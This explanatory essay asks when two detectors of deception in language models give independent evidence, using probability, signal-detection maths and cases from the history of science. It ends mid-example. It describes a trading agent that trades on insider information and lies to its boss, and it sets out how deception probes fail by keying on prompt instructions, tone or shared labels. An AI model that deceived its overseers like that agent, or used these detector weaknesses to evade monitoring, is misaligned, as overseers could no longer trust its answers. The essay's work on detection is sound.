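# When two detectors of the same property in an AI model count as independent evidence

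## What are two detection channels, and why does their agreement look convincing?

A deception detector for a language model is a program that examines the model's answer, or the computation behind it, and returns a score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model capable of this could behave well during safety tests and badly afterwards, and its words alone might reveal little. Existing detectors make many mistakes, so it is natural to look for a second one and to feel more confident when the two agree. How much confidence their agreement justifies depends on whether the second detector adds independent evidence, and people mean several things by "independent".

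Suppose a language model working as a trading agent receives inside information and trades on it, although company policy forbids this. When its boss asks whether it had inside information at the time of the trade, the model says no. Researchers have tested several deception detectors on a similar scenario. A small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers flags the answer as deceptive, and so does a second detector that reads only the text of the conversation. H stands for the answer being deceptive, and not-H for its being honest. Someone who already partly believes the first flag must now decide how much more confident in H the second should make them.

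### What the detectors read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists one after another. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, which in words and without some rescaling steps is:

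residual stream after layer ℓ = residual stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Each layer adds to a running total, so whatever layer 5 contributes is still in the total at layer 20 unless something later cancels it. Detectors at layers 15 and 25 therefore read totals that share the first fifteen layers' contributions, which matters for whether the detectors are independent.

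These numbers may represent properties of the text or of the model's own state. A property represented this way is called a feature, and it often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others, and they warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several internal representations of it.

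A linear probe is the simplest way to look for such a direction. It takes the activations h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps a weighted sum of 0 to a score of 0.5, 2 to about 0.88, and −2 to about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until examples labelled deceptive score high and those labelled honest score low. Nothing in the formula refers to deception, so training fits the weights to whatever separates the two sets of examples.

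A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. After training, researchers look at the texts on which a direction is most active and guess what it stands for. If a direction seems to stand for lying, how strongly it is active can serve as a detector score.

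A text classifier works from the model's input and output, not its activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built two kinds to detect a different property, whether a conversation could lead to serious harm. For the first, they replaced a language model's output layer with a classification layer and trained the whole model on labelled examples. For the second, they gave an unmodified language model the conversation and two possible verdicts, and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

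Each of these detectors gives an answer a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the usual summary across all thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that people would want in practice. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best text classifier caught 55%.

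### One channel from end to end

A detection channel is everything from the model's input or internal state to the detector's score, including the data and labels that trained the detector. It is a better unit to compare than the probe's weights or the classifier's code, which are only the last step, because two detectors with no code in common can still share most of a channel.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one such channel, which begins with pairs of inputs. One input in each pair opens with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other opens with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. Both continue with the same factual statement, which the researchers insert as if the model had written it. About 200 such facts make up the training set. Two channels can already overlap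 at this stage, because a second team may borrow the instructions, the facts or both.

The model, Gemma 2 9B, then processes each input. Any two probes on the same model share this entire stage. If the model represents pretending to lie and actually lying in the same way at some point in the computation, no probe at that point can distinguish them.

Next the researchers take the residual stream at layer 20 for each token of the statement. They discard the last five tokens and average the rest, so that the probe's input covers "The blue whale is the" but doesn't reveal whether the sentence ends truthfully. Two channels can share the layer, the choice of tokens or the averaging. Even when the layers differ, they can share the residual stream's history, as described above. A logistic regression, which has the same form as the probe formula, then learns weights for the averaged activations. Detectors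 differ most visibly at this stage, the readout, since one team may use a linear probe, another a small neural network and a third a sparse autoencoder.

The labels deserve more suspicion than the readout. In this channel, the label "deceptive" means that the input contained the deceptive instruction. Nobody judged whether the model deceived anyone, and the model did not choose its words, because the researchers inserted the statements. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested what a probe can learn from labels of this type. In that study the model wrote its own answers, and in 29 to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive it answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe flagged these cases as reliably as actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively on a 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar allows that the probe may have detected an intention to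 deceive, but the results are equally consistent with a probe that recognises the instruction. A second probe trained on the same labels could also learn to recognise the instruction, and the two would then agree closely about which instruction the model had received.

Better labels are hard to get. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. A transcript can look like a lie when the model is following a learned reflex or playing a part, or when the prompt has changed what it believes. One of their examples is the trading agent, in which the model is told to act as a trading bot with an elaborate persona. Its false answer to the boss might be deception, or it might be a character's line in what the model takes to be fiction. If two detectors learned from labels that count such lines as deception, both will flag them, and both will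 be scored as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

The last step is to set the threshold. To set it for a 1% false positive rate, a team needs a sample of honest answers and an estimate of how high the detector scores them. If two teams use the same sample and it contains no fiction, both detectors may exceed their stated error rate when users ask for short stories.

The second detector in the example reads text instead of using activations and a probe. It still receives the same conversation, and its training labels may come from the same source, as they did for McKenzie and colleagues, who trained their probes and their fine-tuned text classifiers on one synthetic dataset written by GPT-4o and used GPT-4o again to label the test conversations. Any quirk in how GPT-4o classified conversations as high-stakes could therefore affect both detectors and the test labels. The team checked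 samples by hand and found that human and automatic labels mostly matched, which makes a gross error unlikely, but such a check could miss a slight shared bias.

This sort of overlap also occurs between papers. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) presents probes on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a different model and layer from those Natarajan and colleagues used. But it takes its four deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who published an influential deception probe in 2025, and its choice of layer from another earlier paper. Natarajan and colleagues also took evaluation datasets and their default pair of instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

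Some of these stages affect probe performance much more than others. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, factual dataset, token selection and layer, and measured how much each choice contributed to the differences in AUROC. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance, the layer for 2.7%, the dataset for 2.5% and the token selection for 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0% and the layer for 5.8%. These figures describe differences in performance, and two probes can perform equally well while failing on different answers. Still, they are a reason to look at the training instructions before the layer numbers when someone presents two probes as independent evidence.

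### The argument from coincidence

The everyday argument for trusting agreement is about witnesses. If two strangers who have never spoken tell the same detailed story, it is probably true, because they are unlikely to have made up the same details by chance.

A famous example comes from the debate over whether matter consists of molecules, which some scientists still doubted around 1900. One way to persuade them was to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists had estimated it from the viscosity of gases, and in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) put those estimates between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². He admired the reasoning but thought it insufficient, because it relied on uncertain hypotheses and on simplifying assumptions, such as spherical molecules. He said conviction would come if "entirely different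 paths" led to the same values.

One of Perrin's own methods used tiny grains suspended in a liquid. Air thins out with altitude, and the heavier the molecules of a gas, the faster it thins. Perrin reasoned that visible grains jostled by the liquid should obey the same law, each grain counting as one very heavy molecule. He counted the grains at different heights and compared their thinning with that of a gas. This let him calculate the weight of a gas molecule from the weight of a grain, and from that Avogadro's number. An error about the shape of gas molecules would not affect this calculation. Perrin eventually listed thirteen procedures for finding the number. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* gives the usual summary of his case, the "blunt rationale" that thirteen independent procedures would hardly give the same value if there were no molecules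 to count.

Philosophers tend to find this argument compelling, but they agree less on why it works. According to *Jean Perrin and the philosophers' stories* (2020), Perrin used the agreement to support both the values themselves and the assumptions behind each method. In *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, Helgeson calls agreement between measurements intuitively compelling, then asks exactly what conclusion it warrants.

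The argument looks strong when applied to the trading agent. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If their false alarms are unrelated, both will flag an honest answer only once in 10,000 times, so a double flag is very hard to dismiss as a false alarm. If their false alarms always fall on the same answers, both will flag an honest answer once in 100 times, as often as one detector alone. Multiplying the two rates requires conditional independence, meaning that among answers that share the same truth, one detector's result doesn't help predict the other's.

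Perrin also had the advantage that two faulty measurements of Avogadro's number would usually disagree and reveal the error, since a wrong value could land almost anywhere. A detector's flag has only two values, so two detectors that are both wrong about the same answer must agree.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Calling two detectors independent can mean that they differ in code, layer, training method, model or team. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call the general version of this ontic independence, meaning that the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. The philosopher Ian Hacking had this in mind when he trusted different kinds of microscope because they rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Anyone can check for these differences by reading the two methods sections. Stegenga and Menon argue that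 such differences are not enough. One of their cases is a supposed part of the bacterial cell that several preparation methods revealed but that biologists now regard as an artefact.

It can also mean that the detectors err on different cases, which is a statistical claim. To support it, someone has to collect answers known to be honest or deceptive and count how often both detectors fail together in each group. A high rate of agreement doesn't support this claim, because two good detectors agree most of the time just by being right. McKenzie and colleagues offer indirect evidence for their own pair. Combining a probe with a text classifier beat either one alone, even when the classifier was the weaker of the two, and they infer that the two make different types of errors. That inference is fair, but it doesn't establish how many false alarms the two share, which the trading agent's boss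 would need to know.

In the third meaning, two detectors are independent if they detect deception by different routes. A probe might respond to something in the model's state that accompanies an intention to mislead, while the text classifier responds to the contradiction between the tip and the denial. Those would be two routes. Or both might respond to the stiff, formal tone of the denial, which would produce the same scores. They would then share one route through a proxy, which is something correlated with deception that the detectors pick up in its place.

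Detectors that take different routes can still make the same errors. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes trained on instruction pairs often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A text classifier that looks for false statements could flag the same passages for different reasons. Conversely, two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset may disagree on borderline answers because of chance differences in their weights, yet still depend on the same proxy and fail together wherever that proxy is misleading. To find out which route a detector takes, researchers have to intervene, for example by rewriting the denial in a relaxed tone without changing its content and checking whether the score falls.

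## What does it mean for two detectors to be independent evidence?

In elementary probability, two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two good deception detectors can't meet this standard, because deception makes both more likely to flag an answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are deceptive, and each detector flags 90% of the deceptive answers and 10% of the honest ones. Each detector then flags half of all answers, so if they were independent, both detectors would flag the same 25% of answers. But each misses only 10% of the deceptive answers, so they must agree in flagging at least 80% of them, which is at least 40% of all answers.

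Stegenga and Menon borrow an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson in which a newspaper and a radio station report the same baseball game. The reports match because they describe the same game, but the newspaper is still a useful check on the radio. It would not be if its reporter had copied the score from the broadcast, because any error on air would then reappear in print. The two reports are independent evidence if they are no longer linked once the actual result of the game is held fixed.

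Schlosshauer and Wheeler, who study how pieces of evidence cohere, state that if two reports are conditionally independent given a yes-or-no hypothesis, the correlation between them is exactly the product of each one's correlation with the hypothesis. In the example above, each detector has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. If only 1% of answers were deceptive, the same detectors would have a correlation of about 0.07. They would agree on 82% of answers in both cases. Neither the overall correlation nor the rate of agreement is therefore a reliable guide to whether two detectors are independent in the useful sense.

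### The four conditions

Write E1 for the first detector's flag and E2 for the second's, and read P(E1 | H) as the probability of E1 given H. Stegenga and Menon define two pieces of evidence as having conditional probabilistic independence if they meet four conditions:

1. P(H | E1) > P(H)
2. P(H | E2) > P(H)
3. P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)
4. P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = P(E1 | not-H) × P(E2 | not-H)

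Conditions 1 and 2 require each flag on its own to raise the probability of deception. Conditions 3 and 4 require the flags to be conditionally independent, among deceptive answers in condition 3 and among honest answers in condition 4.

To see what follows, take Bayes' theorem in terms of odds, where a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before it × likelihood ratio

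The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under H than under not-H. For the first flag it is LR1 = P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H). For both flags together it is P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not-H). Condition 3 splits the numerator into a product and condition 4 does the same to the denominator, which gives

LR(E1 and E2) = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H)] × [P(E2 | H) / P(E2 | not-H)] = LR1 × LR2

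Conditions 1 and 2 make each ratio greater than 1, so their product is greater than either ratio alone. Two flags therefore support H more strongly than one does.

The four conditions guarantee that two flags give more support than one, but the extra support can be small. Two detectors that each flag 12% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones can satisfy all four conditions, and their double flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.44. Stegenga and Menon make the same point about arguments from coincidence in science, where people usually claim that agreement has a special force, well beyond the extra support that the conditions guarantee.

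Condition 4 is the most worrying because not-H covers many different situations. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach objects that even if a hypothesis is false, some other hypothesis may explain both pieces of evidence, so that seeing one makes the other more likely. Stegenga and Menon find this compelling, but reply that condition 4 was never meant to be sufficient on its own. In the case of deception, honest answers include plain facts, jokes, stories and sincere mistakes. If both detectors tend to flag stories, a false alarm from one suggests that the answer is a story, which makes a false alarm from the other more likely.

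Two detectors can have something in common and still meet the conditions. Stegenga and Menon give the example of methods that both rely on wave optics, a theory so well established that sharing it is safe. If the shared assumption could well be wrong, its failure might explain the agreement. They also concede that experimenters often can't know whether conditions 3 and 4 hold.

### What a second flag is worth

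If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, the prior probability of deception is 1%. Both detectors again flag 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 9. The first detector flags 90 deceptive answers and 990 honest ones, so the probability that an answer it flags is deceptive is 90/1,080, or 8.3%.

If the second detector meets the four conditions, it also flags 90% of those 90 deceptive answers and 10% of those 990 honest ones, which leaves 81 deceptive answers and 99 honest ones. The probability of deception rises to 81/180, or 45%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, it flags the same answers and the probability stays at 8.3%.

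Real pairs will usually fall in between. Suppose each detector's own error rate is unchanged and the two still jointly flag 81% of deceptive answers, but they jointly flag 5% of honest answers instead of the 1% expected under independence.

| Detectors | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alone | 90 | 990 | 9 | 8.3% |
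| Both, as copies | 90 | 990 | 9 | 8.3% |
| Both, independent | 81 | 99 | 81 | 45% |
| Both, with 5% joint false alarms | 81 | 495 | 16.2 | 14% |

Someone who multiplied the ratios in the last case would report 45% when the right figure is 14%. A version of the formula that holds for any two detectors, independent or not, shows where the difference comes from:

LR(E1 and E2) = LR1 × P(E2 | E1, H) / P(E2 | E1, not-H)

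The last factor is how much the second flag changes the odds of deception once the first is known. Of the honest answers that the first detector flags, the second now flags half (5% out of 10%), and of the deceptive ones it still flags 90%. So the second flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, but by itself it would multiply them by 9. If joint false alarms reached 9% of honest answers, the factor would be 1 and the second flag would add no evidence. Above 9%, the second flag would make deception less likely.

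Disagreement between the detectors is also less informative when their errors overlap. If the first flags an answer and the second doesn't, the probability that the answer has the property falls from 8.3% to 1% when the detectors are independent, but only to 1.8% when their joint false-alarm rate is 5%.

Overlap among the deceptive answers, by contrast, mainly increases how many of them the pair misses. Suppose false alarms are independent but the two detectors always catch the same 90 of 100 deceptive answers. A double flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90, slightly better than the 81 of independent detectors, and the probability of deception is 48%. But ten deceptive answers in 100 get past both detectors, compared with one in 100 under independence, so the absence of any flag is much less reassuring. Which overlap matters more therefore depends on whether the pair is used to confirm suspicions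 or to clear answers as safe.

In other cases, sharing a source makes agreement stronger evidence. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare two positive reports from the same experimental set-up with two from different set-ups, when any set-up might be biased towards positive results. Two positives from one set-up make it more likely that this set-up is biased. In their model, repeating the same experiment therefore confirms more than varying it if a positive report from a biased set-up has a higher likelihood ratio than one from an unbiased set-up, and less if it has a lower one. Repetition only confirms more under an unusual kind of bias, but the possibility means that varied evidence isn't better by definition.

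### From flags to scores

A flag discards most of what a detector measures, since a score barely above the threshold counts the same as a very high one. When a detector reports scores, the standard measure of its quality is sensitivity, which here means the gap between the average scores of deceptive and honest answers, divided by the standard deviation within each group.

 

We write d for what psychologists call d′. A detector with d = 0 does no better than chance, and one with d = 2 has an AUROC of about 0.92 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of the same width.

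The mathematics comes from research on perception, since people also combine noisy signals, such as sight and hearing when they judge where a sound came from. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, gives the sensitivity of the best weighted sum of two signals with independent noise as √(d1² + d2²), where d1 and d2 are the sensitivities of the individual signals. Adding a second, equally sensitive signal therefore raises sensitivity by 41%, while adding a signal half as sensitive as the first raises it by only 12%.

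Now let the noise be correlated. Scale both scores, x1 and x2, to have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and let ρ be their correlation among honest answers and, equally, among deceptive ones. The trick is to remove from x2 whatever x1 already predicts, leaving the remainder x2 − ρx1. Within each group this remainder has no correlation with x1, and for jointly Gaussian scores that makes the two independent. Its average differs between the groups by d2 − ρd1, and its variance is 1 − ρ². Its sensitivity squared is therefore (d2 − ρd1)²/(1 − ρ²), and the rule for independent signals gives

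d² = d1² + (d2 − ρd1)²/(1 − ρ²) = (d1² + d2² − 2ρd1d2)/(1 − ρ²)

The middle expression is the easier one to interpret. It is the first detector's contribution plus whatever the second adds. Here are some results for a first detector with d1 = 2.

| Second detector's d2 | Correlation ρ | Combined d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.11 |
| 2 | approaching 1 | approaching 2 |
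| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.33 |

For equally good detectors the formula reduces to d1 × √(2/(1 + ρ)), so the second detector adds less as ρ rises. Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't solve this. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, related the performance of ideal groups of detectors to the number of detectors, the correlation between them and their individual sensitivities. With equal detectors and ρ = 0.5 between every pair, the average of the scores can never exceed a sensitivity of 2.83, however many detectors contribute, and two independent detectors would match that.

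The lower rows of the table are less intuitive. A second detector with d2 = 1.6 performs fairly well by itself, with an AUROC of about 0.87, but at ρ = 0.8 it adds nothing because the first score already contains all the information it uses to separate the groups. At the same correlation, a detector with d2 = 0, which can't separate deceptive answers from honest ones by itself, raises the combined sensitivity to 3.33.

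The second detector helps by cancelling noise in the first. Suppose the first detector gives the trading agent's denial a high score partly because the denial is deceptive and partly because its tone is formal. The second detector measures only formality, which is equally common in honest and deceptive answers. Subtracting 0.8 times the second score from the first reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap of 2 between the groups unchanged, so the groups are now 3.33 standard deviations apart instead of 2.

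High scores from both of these detectors are a reason to doubt that an answer is deceptive. On a scale where honest answers average 0 on both detectors, a first score of 2, typical of a deceptive answer, has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of deception by itself. If the second score is 0, formality can't explain the first, and the ratio rises to about 260. If the second score is also 2, the ratio drops to about 0.04, and the answer is more likely to be honest than it seemed before either detector ran. Averaging the scores would be a mistake here too, because the average has a sensitivity of 1.05, about half that of the first detector alone.

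*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives several examples of this kind. It shows that perfectly correlated variables are redundant, but very highly correlated ones can still complement each other. In one example, two variables are useless individually but separate the classes well together. Similarly, for the trading agent, one detector could report whether the agent received a tip and another whether it claims to have received one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither report alone helps detect deception, but the agent's claim is false exactly when the two reports differ.

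Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask how much a group of neurons reveals about a stimulus. According to *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, positively correlated noise reduces this information when the neurons respond alike, but can increase or reduce it when their responses differ. Detectors can therefore be dependent without being redundant. But people who cite agreement between two detectors usually have two whose scores both rise with deception, and they treat a flag from both as confirmation. In that case, shared noise usually makes the pair less informative.

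### Independent for which claim, and among which answers?

Stegenga and Menon point out that conditional probabilistic independence is relative to a hypothesis, while ontic independence, a difference in materials or theory, is not. A light microscope and an electron microscope differ in construction whatever the hypothesis, but whether their results are independent evidence depends on which hypothesis is being tested.

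Suppose two probes have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive, as Kumar's probe may have done. Each flags 95% of the answers that follow such an instruction and 5% of the others, and their errors are unrelated. The two flags meet all four conditions as evidence that the prompt contained the instruction. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 95/5 = 19, so together they have a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361.

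Now let H be the claim that the answer is deceptive. Suppose every deceptive answer followed the instruction, but so did 10% of the honest ones, because the model sometimes told the truth anyway. Each probe flags 14% of honest answers. If the probes were independent on honest answers, both would flag about 2% of them. Instead, both flag 9.25%, because they nearly always both flag an honest answer that followed the instruction. The likelihood ratio of the double flag is now about 9.8, even though the probes and their scores are the same as before.

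The population of answers matters as well. The earlier pair, with 10% false alarms each and 5% jointly, could arise in the following way. One honest answer in ten is fiction, and each detector wrongly flags 70% of fiction and 3.3% of other honest answers. Within fiction their errors are unrelated, and the same is true outside it. Mixing the two kinds of answer produces both the 10% and the 5%:

- each detector: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.10
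- both detectors: 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.033² = 0.05

If a company deploys this pair where nobody asks for fiction, the detectors are independent. With the same 1% prior and the same performance on deceptive answers, the probability of deception when both flag an answer is 88%. On a story-writing service they are also independent, but the probability is 1.6%. The 14% is correct only for the original mixture. Independence therefore doesn't make agreement strong evidence, and a dependence found in one test set may disappear in another.

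A medical example shows the same effect with scores. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* compares hypothetical populations in which two predictors of disease have the same averages and spreads but different correlations within the sick and healthy groups. The combined model's AUROC rises from 0.770 at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.777 at 0.1 and 0.795 at −0.1. The formula above, with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, gives the same three figures.

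Those differences are small because the correlations are small. For a pair that relies on cancelling noise, a change of population can eliminate the benefit. Suppose a team learns to subtract 0.8 times the formality score on a population where ρ is 0.8. If the team then uses the same weights on a population where ρ is 0, the combined sensitivity falls from 3.33 to 1.56, below the 2 that the first detector achieves alone.

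## Why is a difference in construction not enough?

Counting joint errors would settle whether two detectors are independent evidence, but it requires cases where the truth is known, and these are scarce. People therefore tend to argue that detectors are independent because they are built differently. If one is a linear probe at layer 20 and the other is a language model that reads the transcript, they argue, it would be odd for both to make the same mistake. Scientists have long argued this way about their instruments, and philosophers have studied where the argument fails. Different methods can share a step that nobody thought to compare, and methods that share no step can still tend to be wrong in the same cases.

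### The case for different instruments

In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes an example from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies. Biologists guessed that the dots played a part in the biology of blood, but the microscope might have produced them. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, compared electron micrographs of platelet slices with pictures from a fluorescence microscope. The slices lay on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so he could find the same bit of the same cell in both pictures. The dots were in the same places. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

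Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, and Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. This is a good argument against the idea that either imaging process created the dots, but a weaker one against the idea that something earlier did, because both microscopes viewed the same slices.

Hacking calls such agreement an excellent reason for belief but not a conclusive one, and he doesn't rely on it alone. Microscopists can test their instruments on objects whose structure they already know. They know the structure of the lettered grid, for example, because its makers draw it large in ink and then shrink it photographically. They can also intervene, for instance by injecting fluid into one part of a cell while they watch. Researchers who build deception detectors have few known cases to test them on, so they have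 to rely more on agreement between detectors.

H. M. Collins argued that experimenters can tell that a technique works only by seeing it produce the data they expect, which makes the reasoning circular. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, replies that they can escape the circle by using several techniques that depend on different theories. If the techniques agree, the result doesn't depend on any one theory, even one that a whole scientific community takes for granted.

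Collins's circle fairly describes a team that trusts its probe because it flags the answers the team already considered deceptive. Culp's remedy would be a second detector based on different assumptions about what counts as deception. A text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe would not meet this requirement, because it has the same assumptions built into it.

Hacking's unrelated physics and Culp's unrelated theories are both forms of what Stegenga and Menon call ontic independence. Stegenga and Menon object that people treat it as sufficient for independent evidence.

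### A structure that the preparation created

The best-known warning comes from bacteriology. Fitz-James (1960), in *Participation of the Cytoplasmic Membrane in the Growth and Spore Formation*, described membranous organelles inside *Bacillus* bacteria and named them mesosomes. Several methods supported his finding. As Stegenga and Menon recount, he saw mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, and after several kinds of fixation, the treatment that preserves cells for viewing. He also claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes and tested them in several species.

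Researchers then proposed theories about what mesosomes do. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls that one researcher took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria. In another model, mesosomes attached the cell's DNA to its membrane and divided in two so that the DNA copies could separate.

Around 1967, Nanninga began examining the same kind of bacteria by freeze-fracturing. This technique freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface, with no chemical fixation. He found no mesosomes. When he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, the fixation was the most likely cause. Most biologists eventually came to regard mesosomes as artefacts.

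Stegenga and Menon conclude that Fitz-James's methods had an inferential bottleneck, a shared way of preparing samples. Switching from electrons to light couldn't reveal the problem, because the structures were already in the specimen when it reached the microscope. This diagnosis doesn't cover what Fitz-James saw in living bacteria, which can't have been chemically fixed, and Stegenga and Menon don't explain that observation. They also cite the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who argued that researchers counted agreeing results as support for mesosomes and attributed disagreeing ones to differences in experimental set-up. Counting results this way can make the evidence look more unanimous than it is.

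For deception probes, the training instructions are probably equivalent to the fixative. Suppose two teams use the same pair of instructions and both probes learn to recognise the deceptive instruction, as Kumar's may have done. If one team moves its probe to another layer or replaces it with a small neural network, that is like changing the microscope but not the fixative. To copy Nanninga's experiment, the team would keep the layer and the type of probe and change the instructions. If the trading agent's denial then stopped scoring high, the original score probably depended on the instructions.

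An artefact can still carry information about something else. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports an experiment in which researchers grew *Bacillus subtilis* for 12 hours with and without diaphorin, a compound that inhibits its growth. Structures resembling mesosomes were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. The researchers accept that fixatives produce such structures, but note that they often appear more readily in bacteria exposed to antibacterial agents, which suggests that these agents alter the membrane. Likewise, probes that respond to an instruction to deceive can still help find such instructions.

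### A weak argument for a true conclusion

A claim can be true even if the methods supporting it share a bottleneck. In the early 1940s, biologists knew that material from dead, virulent pneumococci could make harmless living ones virulent. Most assumed that the active substance was a protein, because they thought DNA was too repetitive to have such complex effects. In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation*, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty (1944) reported isolating the active material in highly purified form and concluded that it was DNA.

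Stegenga and Menon list six lines of evidence for this conclusion:

- Its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus were close to those of DNA.
- Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it.
- An enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.
- It absorbed ultraviolet light as DNA does.
- It moved in an electric field as DNA does.
- Its molecular weight was characteristic of DNA.

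Critics replied that the sample might contain a little protein, which might be the real cause. The chemical tests of the time could miss protein that made up as much as 5% of the sample, and a coating of nucleic acid might have protected the protein from the enzymes. Since all six analyses used material purified in the same way, one impurity could have distorted all six results.

The critics found a real weakness in the argument, but its conclusion was right. Greenspan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, praises the study's extraordinary rigour and describes the idea that genes are made of DNA as routine. Even at the time, the six analyses were strong evidence that the sample was mostly DNA, but much weaker evidence that the DNA was the active part.

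Labels that count role-play as deception can be a common source of agreement, like the purified sample. Six detectors may all flag the trading agent as deceptive only because they learned from the same labels. Finding this common source is a reason to lower confidence towards what one detector would justify, but not to believe the agent was honest, since it may still have been deceptive.

An example shows how much a shared step can weaken the evidence from agreement between detectors. The detectors from the earlier examples each flag 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones, and 1% of answers are deceptive. Suppose that 5% of honest answers cause an error in a step that all the detectors share, so that every detector flags them, and that the detectors' other errors are unrelated. The table gives the probability that an answer is deceptive when every detector flags it.

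| Number of detectors | No shared step | Shared step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 12.8% |
| 6 | above 99.9% | 9.7% |

The shared step keeps the joint false alarm rate at 5% or higher, however many detectors there are. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, which corresponds to a 17% probability that the answer is deceptive. Real detectors have a lower ratio because they miss some deceptive answers.

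The probability of deception falls after the second detector. An honest answer that two detectors have flagged is almost always one of the 5% that the shared step gets wrong, so a third detector flags it about 95% of the time, compared with only 90% for a deceptive answer. A third flag is therefore slightly more likely if the answer is honest, and flags from all six detectors are weaker evidence of deception than flags from two.

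### Two clues that count against each other

Stegenga and Menon argue that it isn't enough for two methods to have no questionable step in common. They illustrate this with an invented murder case. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The detective finds a blond hair that must be the murderer's and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. The tests for hair and blood share no substantive assumptions. With 100 suspects, Stegenga and Menon's figures work out as follows.

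| Suspects | Blond and type A | Blond only | Type A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from La Jolla | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 from elsewhere | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

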